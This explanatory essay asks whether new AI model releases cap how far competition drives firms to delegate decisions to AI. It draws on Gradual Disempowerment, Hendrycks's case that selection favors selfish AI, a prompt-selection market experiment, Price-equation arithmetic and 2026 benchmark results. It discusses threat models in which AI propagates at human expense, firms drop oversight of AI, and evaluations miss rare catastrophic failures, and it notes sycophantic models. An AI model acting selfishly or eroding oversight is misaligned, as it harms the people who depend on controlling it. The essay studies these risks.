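# New AI model generations as the variation that competition selects from

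## The argument that competition can only choose among the AI systems on offer

Competition among organizations is a form of selection. Firms that outperform their rivals grow and attract imitators while others shrink or close, so successful practices spread over time. Several writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) expect this process to move more and more decisions from people to machines. They argue that a company or state that lets AI decide will act faster and more cheaply than one that insists on human judgment, and will therefore outcompete it. One reply accepts that this pressure is real but argues that its reach is limited, because competition can only select among options that exist, and the AI systems that exist at any moment are the ones that developers have trained and released.

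Suppose a law firm hands its court strategy to an AI model that is bad at court strategy. The firm saves on salaries but loses cases, and its clients move to a competitor whose lawyers still plan the trial and use the same model only to sort documents. Fiercer competition would ruin the first firm sooner. But once a developer releases a model that plans trials as well as a senior lawyer and costs far less, a firm that refuses to delegate strategy is in trouble. At any given time, then, organizations face a delegation ceiling, which is the most they can hand to the available AI before further delegation does them more harm than good. According to the reply, competition pushes organizations up to the ceiling, and new models raise it.

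### How a model reaches its users

A language model consists largely of its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input text into an output. The developer sets them by training the model, first to predict very large amounts of text and then, in a stage called post-training, to do particular kinds of work better. Recent improvements come increasingly from post-training, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of an international scientific assessment. When the results are good enough, the developer stops training, tests the model and releases it under a version name.

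Most models' weights stay fixed after deployment, so even millions of customer requests do not change the model. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026), an experiment described below, relied on this property by using Claude Sonnet 4.6, which its developer, Anthropic, has committed to keeping unchanged for the model's lifetime. Improvement comes with the next model generation, a newly trained model that the developer releases to replace or join earlier versions.

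Developers also withdraw old versions. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists four stages for a model (active, legacy, deprecated and retired), and requests to a retired model fail. The company has deprecated most of its models about a year after release, according to its *Adapt to new model personas after deprecations*. A customer who prefers last year's model therefore cannot always keep using it. If the developer has published a model's weights for download, however, a copy stays usable for as long as somebody is willing to run it.

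A model on its own only produces text. It needs a scaffold to draft a brief, look up precedents and check the court calendar. A scaffold is the surrounding software, such as prompts, tools, memory files and control code, that turns a model into a working agent. Developers and customers can rewrite it at any time without changing the model's weights. For this reason, Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want regulators to assess the whole agentic system around a model as well as the model itself.

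Continual learning would make improvement less dependent on new releases. The term refers to an AI system's lasting improvement from its own experience after deployment, without a new full training run. A lawyer who loses a motion argues the next one differently, but a model with fixed weights carries a lesson into later requests only if someone, or the agent itself, writes it into a memory file that those requests include. Continual learning can mean keeping such notes, if they make the system durably better, or updating the weights while the system is in use.

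### The case that competition forces delegation

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose control of their societies even if no AI system seizes power and there is no sudden jump in capability. They argue that economies, states and cultures have served human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems needed human work to run. In the United States, wages have made up around 60% of national output for over a century. If AI does the work instead, institutions lose a reason to look after people, and people lose some of the money and standing they could use to object.

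Competition drives the change. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that maintain strict human oversight to fall behind firms willing to cede substantial control to AI, possibly until the stricter firms are no longer viable. Other incentives also favor AI. A firm can copy a trained AI system for the price of computing power, while a human expert takes years to train. Employers face minimum wages, social security contributions and safety rules for human workers that have few equivalents for AI. And once workers and firms expect AI to take over a task, they stop investing in the human skill it requires.

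The passage on oversight, however, begins with the condition that the pressure grows as AI systems become more capable. The firms competing to adopt AI mostly wait for others to produce that increase in capability. The argument therefore needs a steady supply of better systems from outside the competition it describes, and the reply concerns that supply. Kulveit and colleagues could accept all of this and keep their conclusion, since they describe a long transition that need not happen within one model generation, so the reply bears more on the pace of delegation than on where it ends.

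The point about human skill is harder to reconcile with the reply. A delegation ceiling depends on how the AI compares with the person who would otherwise do the work, so it can rise because the person gets worse. If a law firm stops training junior lawyers because it expects better AI, it will have few good senior lawyers in fifteen years, and by then even a mediocre model may be the better choice. This would raise the ceiling without any new model release, but slowly compared with an industry that replaces its models about once a year.

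A more explicitly evolutionary argument comes from Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, starts from three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin formulated for evolution by natural selection. Nothing in them refers to genes or to living things:

- Variation: individuals in a population differ in their traits.
- Retention, or inheritance: later individuals tend to resemble earlier ones.
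- Differential fitness: different variants propagate at different rates.

Hendrycks argues that AI development meets all three conditions. Many AI systems exist, and they differ because an army, a corporation and a private user want different things from them. Developers reuse architectures, data and training environments, so even a model trained from scratch resembles its predecessors. Some systems attract more buyers and imitators than others. He cites the Price equation, an identity for how a population's average trait changes, as the formal basis for this argument. He then draws two separate conclusions. The first is that competition will lead people to cede more and more decisions to AI. The second is that the AI systems that spread will tend to be selfish, meaning that they behave in ways that propagate themselves at human expense, whether or not they have any intentions.

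Both the argument and the reply to it depend on variation. Hendrycks cites a theorem by the statistician Ronald Fisher that the speed of adaptation is proportional to the variation available, so without variation even the strongest selection changes nothing. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) states that every new AI model adds to the variation on which natural selection works. If new models are the main source of variation, whoever controls their release controls how fast adaptation can happen.

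Hendrycks could answer this argument in two ways. First, in his sketch of how a company hands over control, people begin by checking the AI's output carefully. After months or years without a correction, the company drops the checks to save money. Later it replaces detailed instructions with open-ended goals, and gives the AI access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Much of this could happen with one unchanged model, as its users come to trust it. Second, he expects future AI systems to adapt by themselves after release, perhaps with thousands of changes an hour, and to acquire behavior that nobody saw in testing. Competition would then no longer be limited to choosing among periodic releases.

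### Domestication, and the pressure on the breeders

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI development satisfies Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. They write that those conditions are a bare minimum, which dog breeding satisfies too. Breeders have kept aggressive dogs from reproducing for many generations, and most dogs are now meek and obedient. Breeding differs from evolution in the wild in that humans control reproduction. By that test, house cats are only partly domesticated, because they mostly choose their own mates.

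By the same test, AI systems are domesticated, because people decide which ones to develop, approve and release. In Boudry and Friederich's example, GPT-4 did not bring about GPT-5 by competing with other language models in the wild and making slightly altered copies of itself. The variation is also unusual, because engineers who partly understand their systems make large, deliberate changes and borrow freely from rival products, whereas biological lineages mostly accumulate small, undirected changes. Two papers that model AI evolution mathematically also start from human control, but do not assume it will last. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) assumes that humans currently control deployment, funding and replication, and asks whether alignment would last if that control ended. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) expects reproduction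 to stay under human control "at least initially".

Boudry and Friederich's reply answers only one of Hendrycks's two conclusions. It gives a reason to doubt that market competition will breed selfish AI, but no reason to doubt that competition will lead people to delegate to AI, and arguably a reason to expect more delegation. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), which sides with Boudry and Friederich, holds that developers select AI for usefulness, to the point of making it submissive and sycophantic. But a capable and obedient assistant is the kind a law firm would hand its court strategy to. Gradual disempowerment doesn't require selfish machines, so a perfectly domesticated AI population could still bring it about. The part of the domestication argument that also applies to delegation is its narrower observation about who decides what gets released.

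One counter-reply is that the breeders are themselves in a race. Hendrycks argues that even if some developers take care, others will cut corners on safety to get ahead, and that commercial incentives for safety have so far been weaker than the demand for performance. Boudry and Friederich respond that airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer because passengers, regulators and courts punish accidents. The security failures behind the Lockerbie bombing of 1988, for example, contributed to the bankruptcy of Pan Am. They also cite nuclear power, which became safer too. They admit that AI differs from both in important ways, since it has so many uses that regulators cannot list the ways it might fail, and its own engineers do not fully understand how it works. They also warn that "domesticated" does not mean "safe", since an army that breeds AI for lethality has domesticated it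 too.

The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels press the objection further in *Evolvable AI*. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments and control erodes. They doubt that today's industry is safely on the breeder side. Anyone can copy and modify a model with published weights, and even where the developer selects for docility, a downstream platform may select for engagement, and the market may favor fast release over safety. Boudry quotes these objections in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* and replies that selection by many people is still breeding. Medieval farmers, for example, produced their crop varieties through countless uncoordinated choices. Boudry also argues that varied tastes make it less likely that a single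 dangerous type will win everywhere.

*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, July 2026) argues that people can judge increasingly complex AI only by its outward behavior, and that such tests are poor at revealing rare catastrophic failures. Boudry's *What Does AI Want?* concedes that this is probably true and carries some risk, but points out that dog breeders worked the same way for millennia. That is a fair answer about selfishness, but it doesn't resolve the problem for delegation. The law firm in the opening example loses because clients notice its verdicts. Where harm from bad decisions is rare or takes years to appear, a firm that has delegated too much looks cheaper and better in the meantime. It grows and others copy it, so competition can push organizations past the delegation ceiling as well as up to it.

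It is unclear how strong the pressure on developers is. The blog post *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that Kulveit and colleagues never make this pressure concrete. It notes that there are few leading AI companies and few leading states, that governments can regulate the companies, and that none of the people in charge wants to lose control altogether. Pressure may be strongest among the thousands of firms that use AI and weaker among the handful that train it. If so, the few who decide on releases have more room to wait than their customers do. Still, the counter-reply does show that human control over releases is not a free choice. A developer in a race will release sooner and test less, though it still cannot release a model it has not managed to train.

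### Models, ways of using them, and organizations

Competition can select among AI models, among ways of using a model, and among the organizations that use models. A new release plays a different role in each kind of selection, and the writers above are often discussing different kinds.

Models compete for customers, computing power and further investment. A release adds a new variant and a retirement removes an old one. The reply therefore holds almost by definition, because customers cannot choose a model that nobody offers. Developers do much of the selection before release, and customers see only the result. Eric Drexler, a writer on advanced technology whom Boudry quotes, notes that selection in machine learning works on parameters, architectures and training procedures rather than on whole systems that struggle to survive.

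Customers of the same model differ in the prompt and the rest of the scaffold, the permissions they grant and the checks they keep. In an example from Hendrycks, one company instructs its AI not to break the law, while a less scrupulous one instructs its AI not to get caught. This variation does not depend on a new release, and the experiment by Pilgrim and colleagues shows how large an effect selection can have when it acts on such variation.

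Each market had twenty agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differing only in their system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes each task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent had to multiply two pairs of five-digit numbers and subtract one product from the other. Agents began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In the other, errors carried no penalty, but each token of output (a word or piece of a word) cost one unit. A new agent replaced each one that went bankrupt, using a rewritten copy of a prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors. The agents had no memory, received no feedback, and never learned what the market paid for.

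| Market | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens per task, first round | Tokens per task, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| No payments, random replacement | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

The figures are averages over ten runs of each market. Accuracy also rose in the control (the last row), though not by a statistically significant amount, so part of the improvement in the first market may reflect the tendency of rewritten prompts to become more elaborate. That tendency does not explain the collapse in accuracy in the second market. Agents that wrote less also calculated worse (the correlation between an agent's token use and its accuracy was 0.82), and a market that charged only for length reduced accuracy as a side effect.

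No new model entered any of these markets, yet final accuracy ranged from 10% to 94%. Performance can therefore change while a model's weights stay fixed, and an organization can find more to delegate by learning to use the model it already has. But selection only uncovered what Claude Sonnet 4.6 could already do when a prompt led it to work through the sum at length. For a task beyond the model, there may be no such prompt to find. The second market also qualifies the example of the law firm. Bad court strategy is ruinous if clients pay for verdicts, but the firm with the bad model may well outcompete its rivals if clients pay for quick, cheap filings and cannot judge their quality.

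A new model release changes the environment for ways of using a model. Prompts and checking routines that people tuned to the old model may not work with the new one, or may no longer be needed, so people partly restart the search for good ones.

Organizations differ in how much they delegate to AI, which tasks they choose and how fast they move. A model that goes on sale to everybody on the same day adds no difference between them, but it changes how profitable their choices are. A degree of delegation that was ruinous last month may now be profitable, and firms already inclined to it gain an advantage. Traits also don't necessarily pass from one level to another. Boudry (2025) observes in *The Selfish Machine* that ruthless competition among AI companies does not make their products ruthless. By the same reasoning, a docile model does not restrain the firm that uses it. Kulveit and colleagues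 are mainly concerned with organizations, and Boudry and Friederich with models, so both could be right.

If new model releases set the limit on how much people delegate, delegation should rise when a new generation arrives and level off until the next. If people instead steadily delegate more to an unchanged model, they had been delegating much less than the model allowed because of something else, such as habit, poor scaffolds or a lack of trust.

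It is also unclear whether learning after deployment would differ in kind from faster releases. In a release, somebody tests a particular version and decides to put it into service, usually for all customers at once. A system that learned from its users but went through the same test every week, or every few hours, would still fit that description, and the ceiling on what competition can select would rise in smaller, more frequent steps. If different customers' copies each learned separately between tests, the description would no longer fit, because new variation would appear without anyone having decided to release it.

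## A worked example of firms competing with a fixed set of models

A small numerical example makes the reply more precise. In it, an industry's firms differ only in how much they delegate to AI, and developers release no new models. The Price equation, which Hendrycks cites to support his argument, separates the effect of competition between the firms from the effect of changes inside them.

### The Price equation

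Let z be the share of its decisions that a firm delegates to AI. Let w be the firm's growth factor, meaning its size at the end of a period divided by its size at the start, so that a firm with w = 1.2 grows by 20%. A bar marks an average across the industry, in which larger firms count for more. The change in average delegation over one period is then

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w Δz)/w̄

The selection term contains the covariance, Cov(w, z), which is positive when firms that delegate more also grow faster, and zero when growth is unrelated to delegation. In the within-firm term, Δz is the change in a firm's own delegation during the period, and E is the average over the industry, with extra weight on firms that grow.

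The evolutionary biologist Steven Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, derives the formula in a few lines. Write q for a firm's share of the industry at the start. Its share at the end is q′ = q w/w̄, because a firm that grows faster than average gains share. Average delegation at the end is the sum of q′z′ over all firms, where z′ is a firm's new level of delegation. Subtracting the starting average, which is the sum of qz, and rearranging gives

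Δz̄ = Σ (q′ − q) z + Σ q′ (z′ − z)

One sum contains only changes in the firms' shares of the industry, and the other only changes inside firms. Substituting q w/w̄ for q′ turns them into the covariance and the expectation above.

The equation is an identity, so it holds for any industry, whatever drives the change. Critics, including the mathematical biologist Martin Nowak, have dismissed it as a tautology that people mistake for a model. Frank agrees that it is a tautology in the mathematical sense but thinks its separation of selection from everything else is valuable. He also grants that following a population through several rounds of selection requires further assumptions about how fast each type grows and how it changes. In the example below, the results come from those assumptions, and the equation only separates the effect of selection from the rest.

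### Three groups of firms

Three groups of firms, equal in total size, delegate 10%, 20% and 40% of their decisions to the same AI models. The delegation ceiling is 40%. Up to that ceiling, a firm that delegates a share z of its decisions grows by a factor of w = 1 + z per period, so the groups grow by 10%, 20% and 40%. Each percentage point of delegation above the ceiling reduces growth by one point, so a firm that delegated 60% would grow by only 20%. No firm changes how much it delegates, so the within-firm term is zero.

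Average delegation starts at 23.3% and the average growth factor at 1.233. The covariance of w and z is 0.0156. Dividing it by 1.233 gives 0.0126, so average delegation rises by about 1.3 percentage points in the first period, to 24.6%. Repeating the calculation gives the following path:

| Periods elapsed | Industry share of 10% firms | Industry share of 20% firms | Industry share of 40% firms | Average delegation |
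|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 23.3% |
| 1 | 30% | 32% | 38% | 24.6% |
| 5 | 17% | 26% | 57% | 29.7% |
| 10 | 7% | 16% | 77% | 34.7% |
| 20 | 1% | 4% | 95% | 38.9% |
| 30 | 0% | 1% | 99% | 39.8% |

The average approaches 40% but cannot pass it, since no firm delegates more than that. It also slows down along the way, for a reason that Fisher's theorem makes exact. Take the growth factor itself as the trait, so that w replaces z in the Price equation. The covariance of w with itself is its variance, and if each firm's growth factor stays the same, what remains is

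Δw̄ = Var(w)/w̄

A variance is never negative, so selection alone cannot lower average growth. In the first period it raises the average growth factor from 1.233 to 1.246. As the 40% firms come to dominate, the variance shrinks, and once all the firms are alike, selection no longer changes the average. Before modeling AI systems that design their successors, *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* derives the same result and shows that, without mutation, a population ends up with the fittest type that was present at the start.

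In this example, 40% is both the ceiling and the most that any firm has tried, but these are separate limits. If the boldest firms had delegated only 30%, the average would have stopped at 30%, although the models would have supported more. If a fourth group had delegated 60%, it would have grown more slowly than the 40% firms and lost its share of the industry to them. The available models determine which levels of delegation can survive competition, but competition can spread a level only after some firm has tried it.

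### What happens when a better model arrives

Suppose almost every firm now delegates 40%, and a developer releases a model that raises the ceiling to 70%. Under the growth rule, firms that delegate 40% still grow by 40%. No firm delegates more than before, so the average doesn't change. The 30-point gap between what the model could be trusted to do and what firms let it do is called a deployment overhang.

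A better model would probably also help firms at their current level of delegation. If it multiplied every firm's growth factor by the same amount, that amount would cancel out of the selection term and the firms' shares would change as before. If it made delegation more rewarding, selection would work faster. With w = 1 + 2z, for example, the average across the original three groups would have risen by 2.1 points in the first period instead of 1.3, but it would still have stopped at 40%.

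Delegation starts to rise again when some firms try more of it. If firms that make up 1% of the industry raise their delegation from 40% to 70%, they now grow by 70% per period. Before the release, the same change would have cut their growth from 40% to 10% per period, and their share of the industry would have shrunk. After 24 periods they make up about half of the industry, and average delegation is about 55%. After 48 periods they make up 99%.

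The other firms could also copy them. If every firm moved to 70% within one period, average delegation would rise by 30 points without any selection between firms, so the whole increase would fall under the within-firm term. Even small changes within firms can outweigh selection. If the most cautious third of the original industry had raised its delegation from 10% to 15% in the first period, the average would have risen by 1.5 points, more than the 1.3 points that came from differences in growth.

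If each period in the example is a year, the boldest firms take 24 years to reach half of the industry, even with a lead of 30 percentage points in annual growth, which is far larger than most firms could hope for. Developers replace their models about once a year, so growth and bankruptcy alone would leave firms many model generations behind. For delegation to keep up with releases, firms would have to change their own practices, whether because they fear their rivals, want to copy them or see an opportunity.

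### A new variant or a changed environment

Whether a release adds variation depends on what the population consists of. In a population of AI models, a release is a new variant. If the trait is the ceiling a model allows, the average ceiling rises as customers move from models with a 40% ceiling to one with a 70% ceiling.

The Price equation requires an ancestor for every later member of the population. One can count the new model as a descendant of the previous version or as an entrant from outside. If it is a descendant, the improvement happens between parent and offspring. In both cases the developer makes the improvement, and customers only determine how widely it spreads.

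If the population consists of ways of delegating, the release only changes the environment and adds no new variant, much as a wetter climate can favor broad-leaved plants without producing them.

Fisher used "environment" in a second sense, for all change that selection does not explain, and *Universal constraints on selection strength in lineage trees* (2020) still calls the Price equation's second term the "environment change term". Frank warns that the word causes confusion, because the second term includes every cause of change other than selection, even lightning strikes. When the trait is delegation, a new model has its effect through w, the growth that firms get from delegating. It does not by itself contribute to the second term, since no firm delegates more merely because the model exists.

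A change of environment can raise or lower a whole industry's performance without one type of firm displacing another. *The Anatomy of the U.S. Manufacturing Productivity Slowdown* (Lashkari and Pearce, 2026) describes what may be a case of this. Labor productivity in American manufacturing grew by about 3.5% a year from 1987 to 2007, then hardly at all from 2010 to 2022. Large firms and their smaller rivals both followed this pattern. Firms spent more on research over the period but got less productivity out of it, which is consistent with useful ideas becoming harder to find. The most productive firms kept improving, but they were too small to affect the total much.

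The claim that new model generations are the variation that competition selects from therefore holds for models but not for firms, which already vary in how much they delegate. The available models still limit how much delegation competition can sustain. Below that limit, delegation can keep rising without a new release for as long as firms keep trying more of it.

Whether a change counts as selection or as change within a firm also depends on the level of comparison. *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (Frank, 2011) shows that selection within a group appears as a change in transmission when one compares groups. Suppose a bank lets ten departments use the same model in different ways and then imposes the most profitable way on all of them. The bank has selected among ten variants, but in a comparison of banks, this counts as one bank changing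 its practice. So finding that most change happens within firms would not rule out selection among ways of using AI.

*Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) simulates competition between ways of using an AI that never improves. People in the model learn a skill by imitating the most skilled person they can find. Most fall short, but the population progresses through the few who do better than the person they imitate. Some people use no AI, some use it as a complement that advises them, and some use it as a substitute that does most of the work. In the main comparison, complement use reduces the average shortfall by 20% and the spread of results by 5%, while substitute use reduces both by 50%. People also tend to adopt the AI habits of those who perform better than they do.

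A population that adopts substitute use does better at first, but one that adopts complement use overtakes it after 18 generations, because its more varied results include more exceptional ones to learn from. When the habits compete within one well-mixed population, however, substitute use drives out the others. Complement use can win only if people belong to groups with strong boundaries, so that a group's better long-run performance benefits its own members. The percentages are assumptions, so the simulation cannot predict how any real profession will fare, but it shows that individuals may gain from delegating more than is good for their population. Competition pushes firms toward the ceiling that is best for each firm, and the best level for the industry may be lower.

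### How economists separate search from selection

Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter draw a similar distinction in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982). They describe firms as following routines, or established ways of producing, pricing, hiring and investing. Firms search for better routines by experimenting or imitating others, especially when their profits disappoint them. Selection occurs as profitable firms expand and unprofitable ones contract. In these terms, a firm that tries delegating 70% is searching, and its growth at the expense of more cautious rivals is selection. A new model makes some searches more rewarding, but firms still have to carry them out.

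Nobody has decades of data on how much firms delegate to AI, but there is plenty on productivity. Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan (2001), in *Aggregate Productivity Growth*, examined American manufacturing between 1977 and 1987. They measured multifactor productivity, which is output relative to the combined input of labor, capital and materials, and it grew by about 10% over the decade in the average industry. They then divided this growth into parts by two methods:

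| Source of growth | Method using initial shares of output | Method using average shares of output |
|---|---|---|
| Change within continuing plants | 48% | 65% |
| Shifts of output between continuing plants | −8% | 10% |
| Cross term: plants that became more productive and also gained share | 34% | (divided between the rows above) |
| Entry and exit of plants | 26% | 25% |

The Price equation weights each plant's improvement by its share at the end of the period, so it counts the cross term as change within plants. Counted this way, improvement inside continuing plants accounts for 82% of the growth in the 1977–87 figures. Shifts toward plants that were already more productive contributed nothing on balance, and the replacement of old plants by new ones accounted for the rest.

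These shares vary, however. With the first method, Foster and colleagues found that change within plants contributed −9% of growth in 1977–82, a period that ended in a severe slump, and 52% in the recovery of 1982–87. In the earlier studies they reviewed, its share ranged from 23% to 100%. The shares also do not measure how much competition matters, because a plant may improve in response to pressure from rivals.

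Recent work is similarly mixed. *Sources of Productivity Growth by Firm Size* (Fukao, Kim and Kwon, 2026) applied the method with initial shares to Japanese firms from 2000 to 2019. Change within firms explained most of the ups and downs in productivity growth, but its contribution was negative in 2015–19, when nearly half of the positive contributions came from firms that became more productive while gaining market share.

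*Ownership and Non-Neutral Technological Change* (2026) uses a related method to give figures for China's state-owned firms between 1999 and 2008. Improvement within surviving firms added 1.192 to its index of labor productivity, shifts between them added 0.036, and the exit of other firms added 0.213. Excluding new entrants, improvement within survivors accounts for 83% of the increase. But selection may work differently where the government owns the firms.

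Shifts between firms also sometimes mattered most, or reduced productivity. *Worker Quality, Matching and Productivity Slowdown* (2025) attributes all of a slowdown in measured productivity growth to shifts of output between firms. *Productivity slowdown and firm demographics* (Alais and Scott, 2025) found that in France between 2003 and 2022, movements of labor between firms reduced productivity, and surviving firms also tended to become less productive. These studies measure productivity, not delegation, so none of their shares carries over directly to AI. But they make it unsafe to assume that new practices spread mainly because the firms that use them displace the others.

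### Assumptions that could break the example

The example gives every firm the same ceiling, but in practice a firm with orderly records and easily checked work can delegate more to a given model than other firms can. Suppose the ceiling is 20% for disorganized firms and 40% for organized ones. Under the example's growth rule, a disorganized firm grows by 20% if it delegates 20% of its work, but stops growing if it copies a rival's 40%. Average delegation still rises toward 40%, but only because organized firms take over the industry. A disorganized firm can also raise its ceiling by putting its records in order, without waiting for a new model.

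The rule w = 1 + z is even more doubtful. It assumes that delegation makes a firm more productive and that productivity makes it grow, but the evidence for the second step is weak. *Productivity, market selection, and corporate growth* (Dosi, Moschella and colleagues, 2015) compared manufacturers in France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. It found only a weak relationship between productivity and growth in all four countries, although growth responded more to changes in a firm's relative productivity than to the level of that productivity. It concluded that learning within firms outweighs market selection. *Corporate performances and market selection* (Secchi, 2010) reports that growth among Italian and French industrial firms had little or no connection with productivity or profitability.

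Selection would be much slower if delegation had less effect on growth. With a tenth of the assumed effect, so that w = 1 + 0.1z, average delegation would rise by 0.15 points in the first period and take about 160 periods to reach the 38.9% that it reached after 20 in the table. The first step, from delegation to productivity, is also uncertain. In a study that Foster and colleagues cite, plants with advanced technology were more productive than others, but adopting the technology was only weakly related to improvements in productivity. Firms that are already productive may be more likely to buy new technology. A survey that found faster growth among heavy users of AI could be misleading for the same reason.

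Firms also disappear for reasons other than failure. Fukao and colleagues found that firms leaving the market in Japan lowered overall productivity, because on balance they were more productive than the industry average. Mergers accounted for about half of this effect. If a larger competitor bought an AI-heavy firm, the example would give that firm a growth factor of zero, as if it had failed, even though the buyer may adopt its methods throughout the merged company.

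Firms can also make mistakes when they copy each other. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* reviews a biological result called survival of the flattest. A type with very high fitness can lose to a less fit type if small copying errors ruin its offspring but do little harm to the other's. Delegating 70% might be profitable only with a delicate arrangement of prompts, permissions and checks that imitators usually get wrong. A cruder arrangement that delegates 50% could then spread further, and average delegation would settle below the ceiling even though 70% had worked for some firms.

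The example also assumes that the losses from excessive delegation arrive in the same period as the savings. If they arrive years later, a firm that delegates 60% to a model with a 40% ceiling may grow by 60% per period until then, instead of 20%, and competition pushes average delegation past the ceiling. Average delegation may not fall quickly when the losses arrive, because the more cautious firms may already have gone out of business.

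## Claude Mythos and Fable in 2026: what a new generation added and who received it

In the worked example, a new model raised the delegation ceiling from 40% to 70%. Nobody can measure the ceiling of a real industry directly, but the Remote Labor Index gives a fairly close estimate for one kind of work. It measures the share of freelance projects that an AI agent can finish at least as well as the professional who originally did them. The best agent's score rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 41.3% in November 2026.

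### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains 240 projects, most of them from freelancers on Upwork. The projects include floor plans, 3D models, animated advertisements, sound mixes and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few large projects raise the averages to 28.9 hours and $633.

An agent receives the client's brief and the necessary files, then works alone until it delivers a result. Three people compare the result with the professional's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass by majority vote. Many early failures were basic. Some agents delivered corrupt files, for example, or an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes.

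The table combines results from Mazeika and colleagues, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* and, for November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

| Date of results | Model or agent | Automation rate | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | GPT-5 | 0.8% or 1.7% | Two different scaffolds |
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | Its own agent software |
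| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | Claude Cowork scaffold |
| Mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | Stronger scaffold, up to $50 per project |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | Stronger scaffold, up to $50 per project |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | Stronger scaffold, up to $150 per project |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | Highest effort setting |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | Highest effort setting |
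| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | Highest effort setting |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | Below its highest effort setting |

### How much better use of the older models could have achieved

Some of the rise comes from giving the agents more time, software and feedback. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for the research institute Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) suspected that the first tests understated what the models could do. Most agents had one hour for work that takes a person days, and they lacked much of the software they needed. In the mid-2026 tests, they had up to 24 hours and more than 30 professional programs. A second agent also acted as a demanding client, sending work back for revision until it accepted the result or the budget ran out.

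One of GPT-5's two results is twice the other, which gives a rough idea of how much a scaffold can matter. If better conditions had also doubled the score of the best agent of 2025, it would have reached 5%. To explain the whole rise, they would have had to multiply its score by more than sixteen. Claude Opus 4.5 had more time and more software than the first group of models, but Brand and Burnham report that it scored only about 4%.

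Fable 5 scored almost twice as high as Opus 4.8 in the same round of tests, but with three times the budget. The Center for AI Safety gave it a larger budget because it costs more per token, and set both limits to keep too many runs from reaching them. Anthropic's November figures are harder to explain by spending. Fable 5.2 scored more than twice as high as Fable 5.1, which was about ten weeks older, even though Anthropic ran Fable 5.1 at its highest effort setting and Fable 5.2 at a lower one.

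Better scaffolds may also need better models. GPT-5 did worse with a scaffold that let it operate graphical programs than with one that mainly used typed commands, and Mazeika and colleagues concluded that models could not yet make full use of such an environment. By mid-2026 the Center for AI Safety was giving every agent a tool for operating graphical programs, which it intended as an improvement. A firm that had built the 2026 scaffold a year earlier might have gained little from it until a new model arrived.

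Measuring exactly how much of the rise came from new models and how much from better use of old ones would require running the October 2025 models under November 2026 conditions. But these figures suggest that better use of the old models could have added a few percentage points, and that most of the rise required new ones. So for this kind of work, releases quickly raised the limit on what firms could delegate.

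### Why success on a test is not delegation in a firm

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by time horizons. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has models attempt the same tasks. A model's time horizon is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes with 50% success. In March 2025, the longest time horizon was about an hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models and a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or a tenfold increase in a year. The 27-hour figure comes from newer, harder tasks, so it is not strictly comparable with the earlier one.

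A firm cannot simply hand over 27-hour tasks, because the model would fail at half of them. The horizon for success in 80% of attempts is much shorter. METR has also listed ways its tasks differ from office work: a computer can score them automatically, the model doesn't have to coordinate with anybody, and few carry a severe penalty for mistakes. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin uses this list to argue that the results show almost nothing about whether AI will replace knowledge workers.

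That conclusion seems too strong, since the Remote Labor Index uses real commissions and human judges, and its scores have also risen steeply. But the index doesn't support using time horizons as a general measure. The Center for AI Safety found that agents were no less likely to succeed at projects that had taken professionals longer. They couldn't do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but finished some digital art and coding in minutes that would have taken a person hours. Within software and AI research, Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that internal data from OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons in real work. At 80% success, OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict.

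The automation rate is a limited guide to delegation, because delegating can become profitable while the model still fails most of the time. A firm that gave every project in the index to Fable 5 would have received an acceptable result about once in six attempts. If each attempt had used the full $150, an acceptable result would have cost about $950, well above the average freelancer's fee of $633. At a success rate of 41.3%, the same spending per attempt would reduce that cost to about $360.

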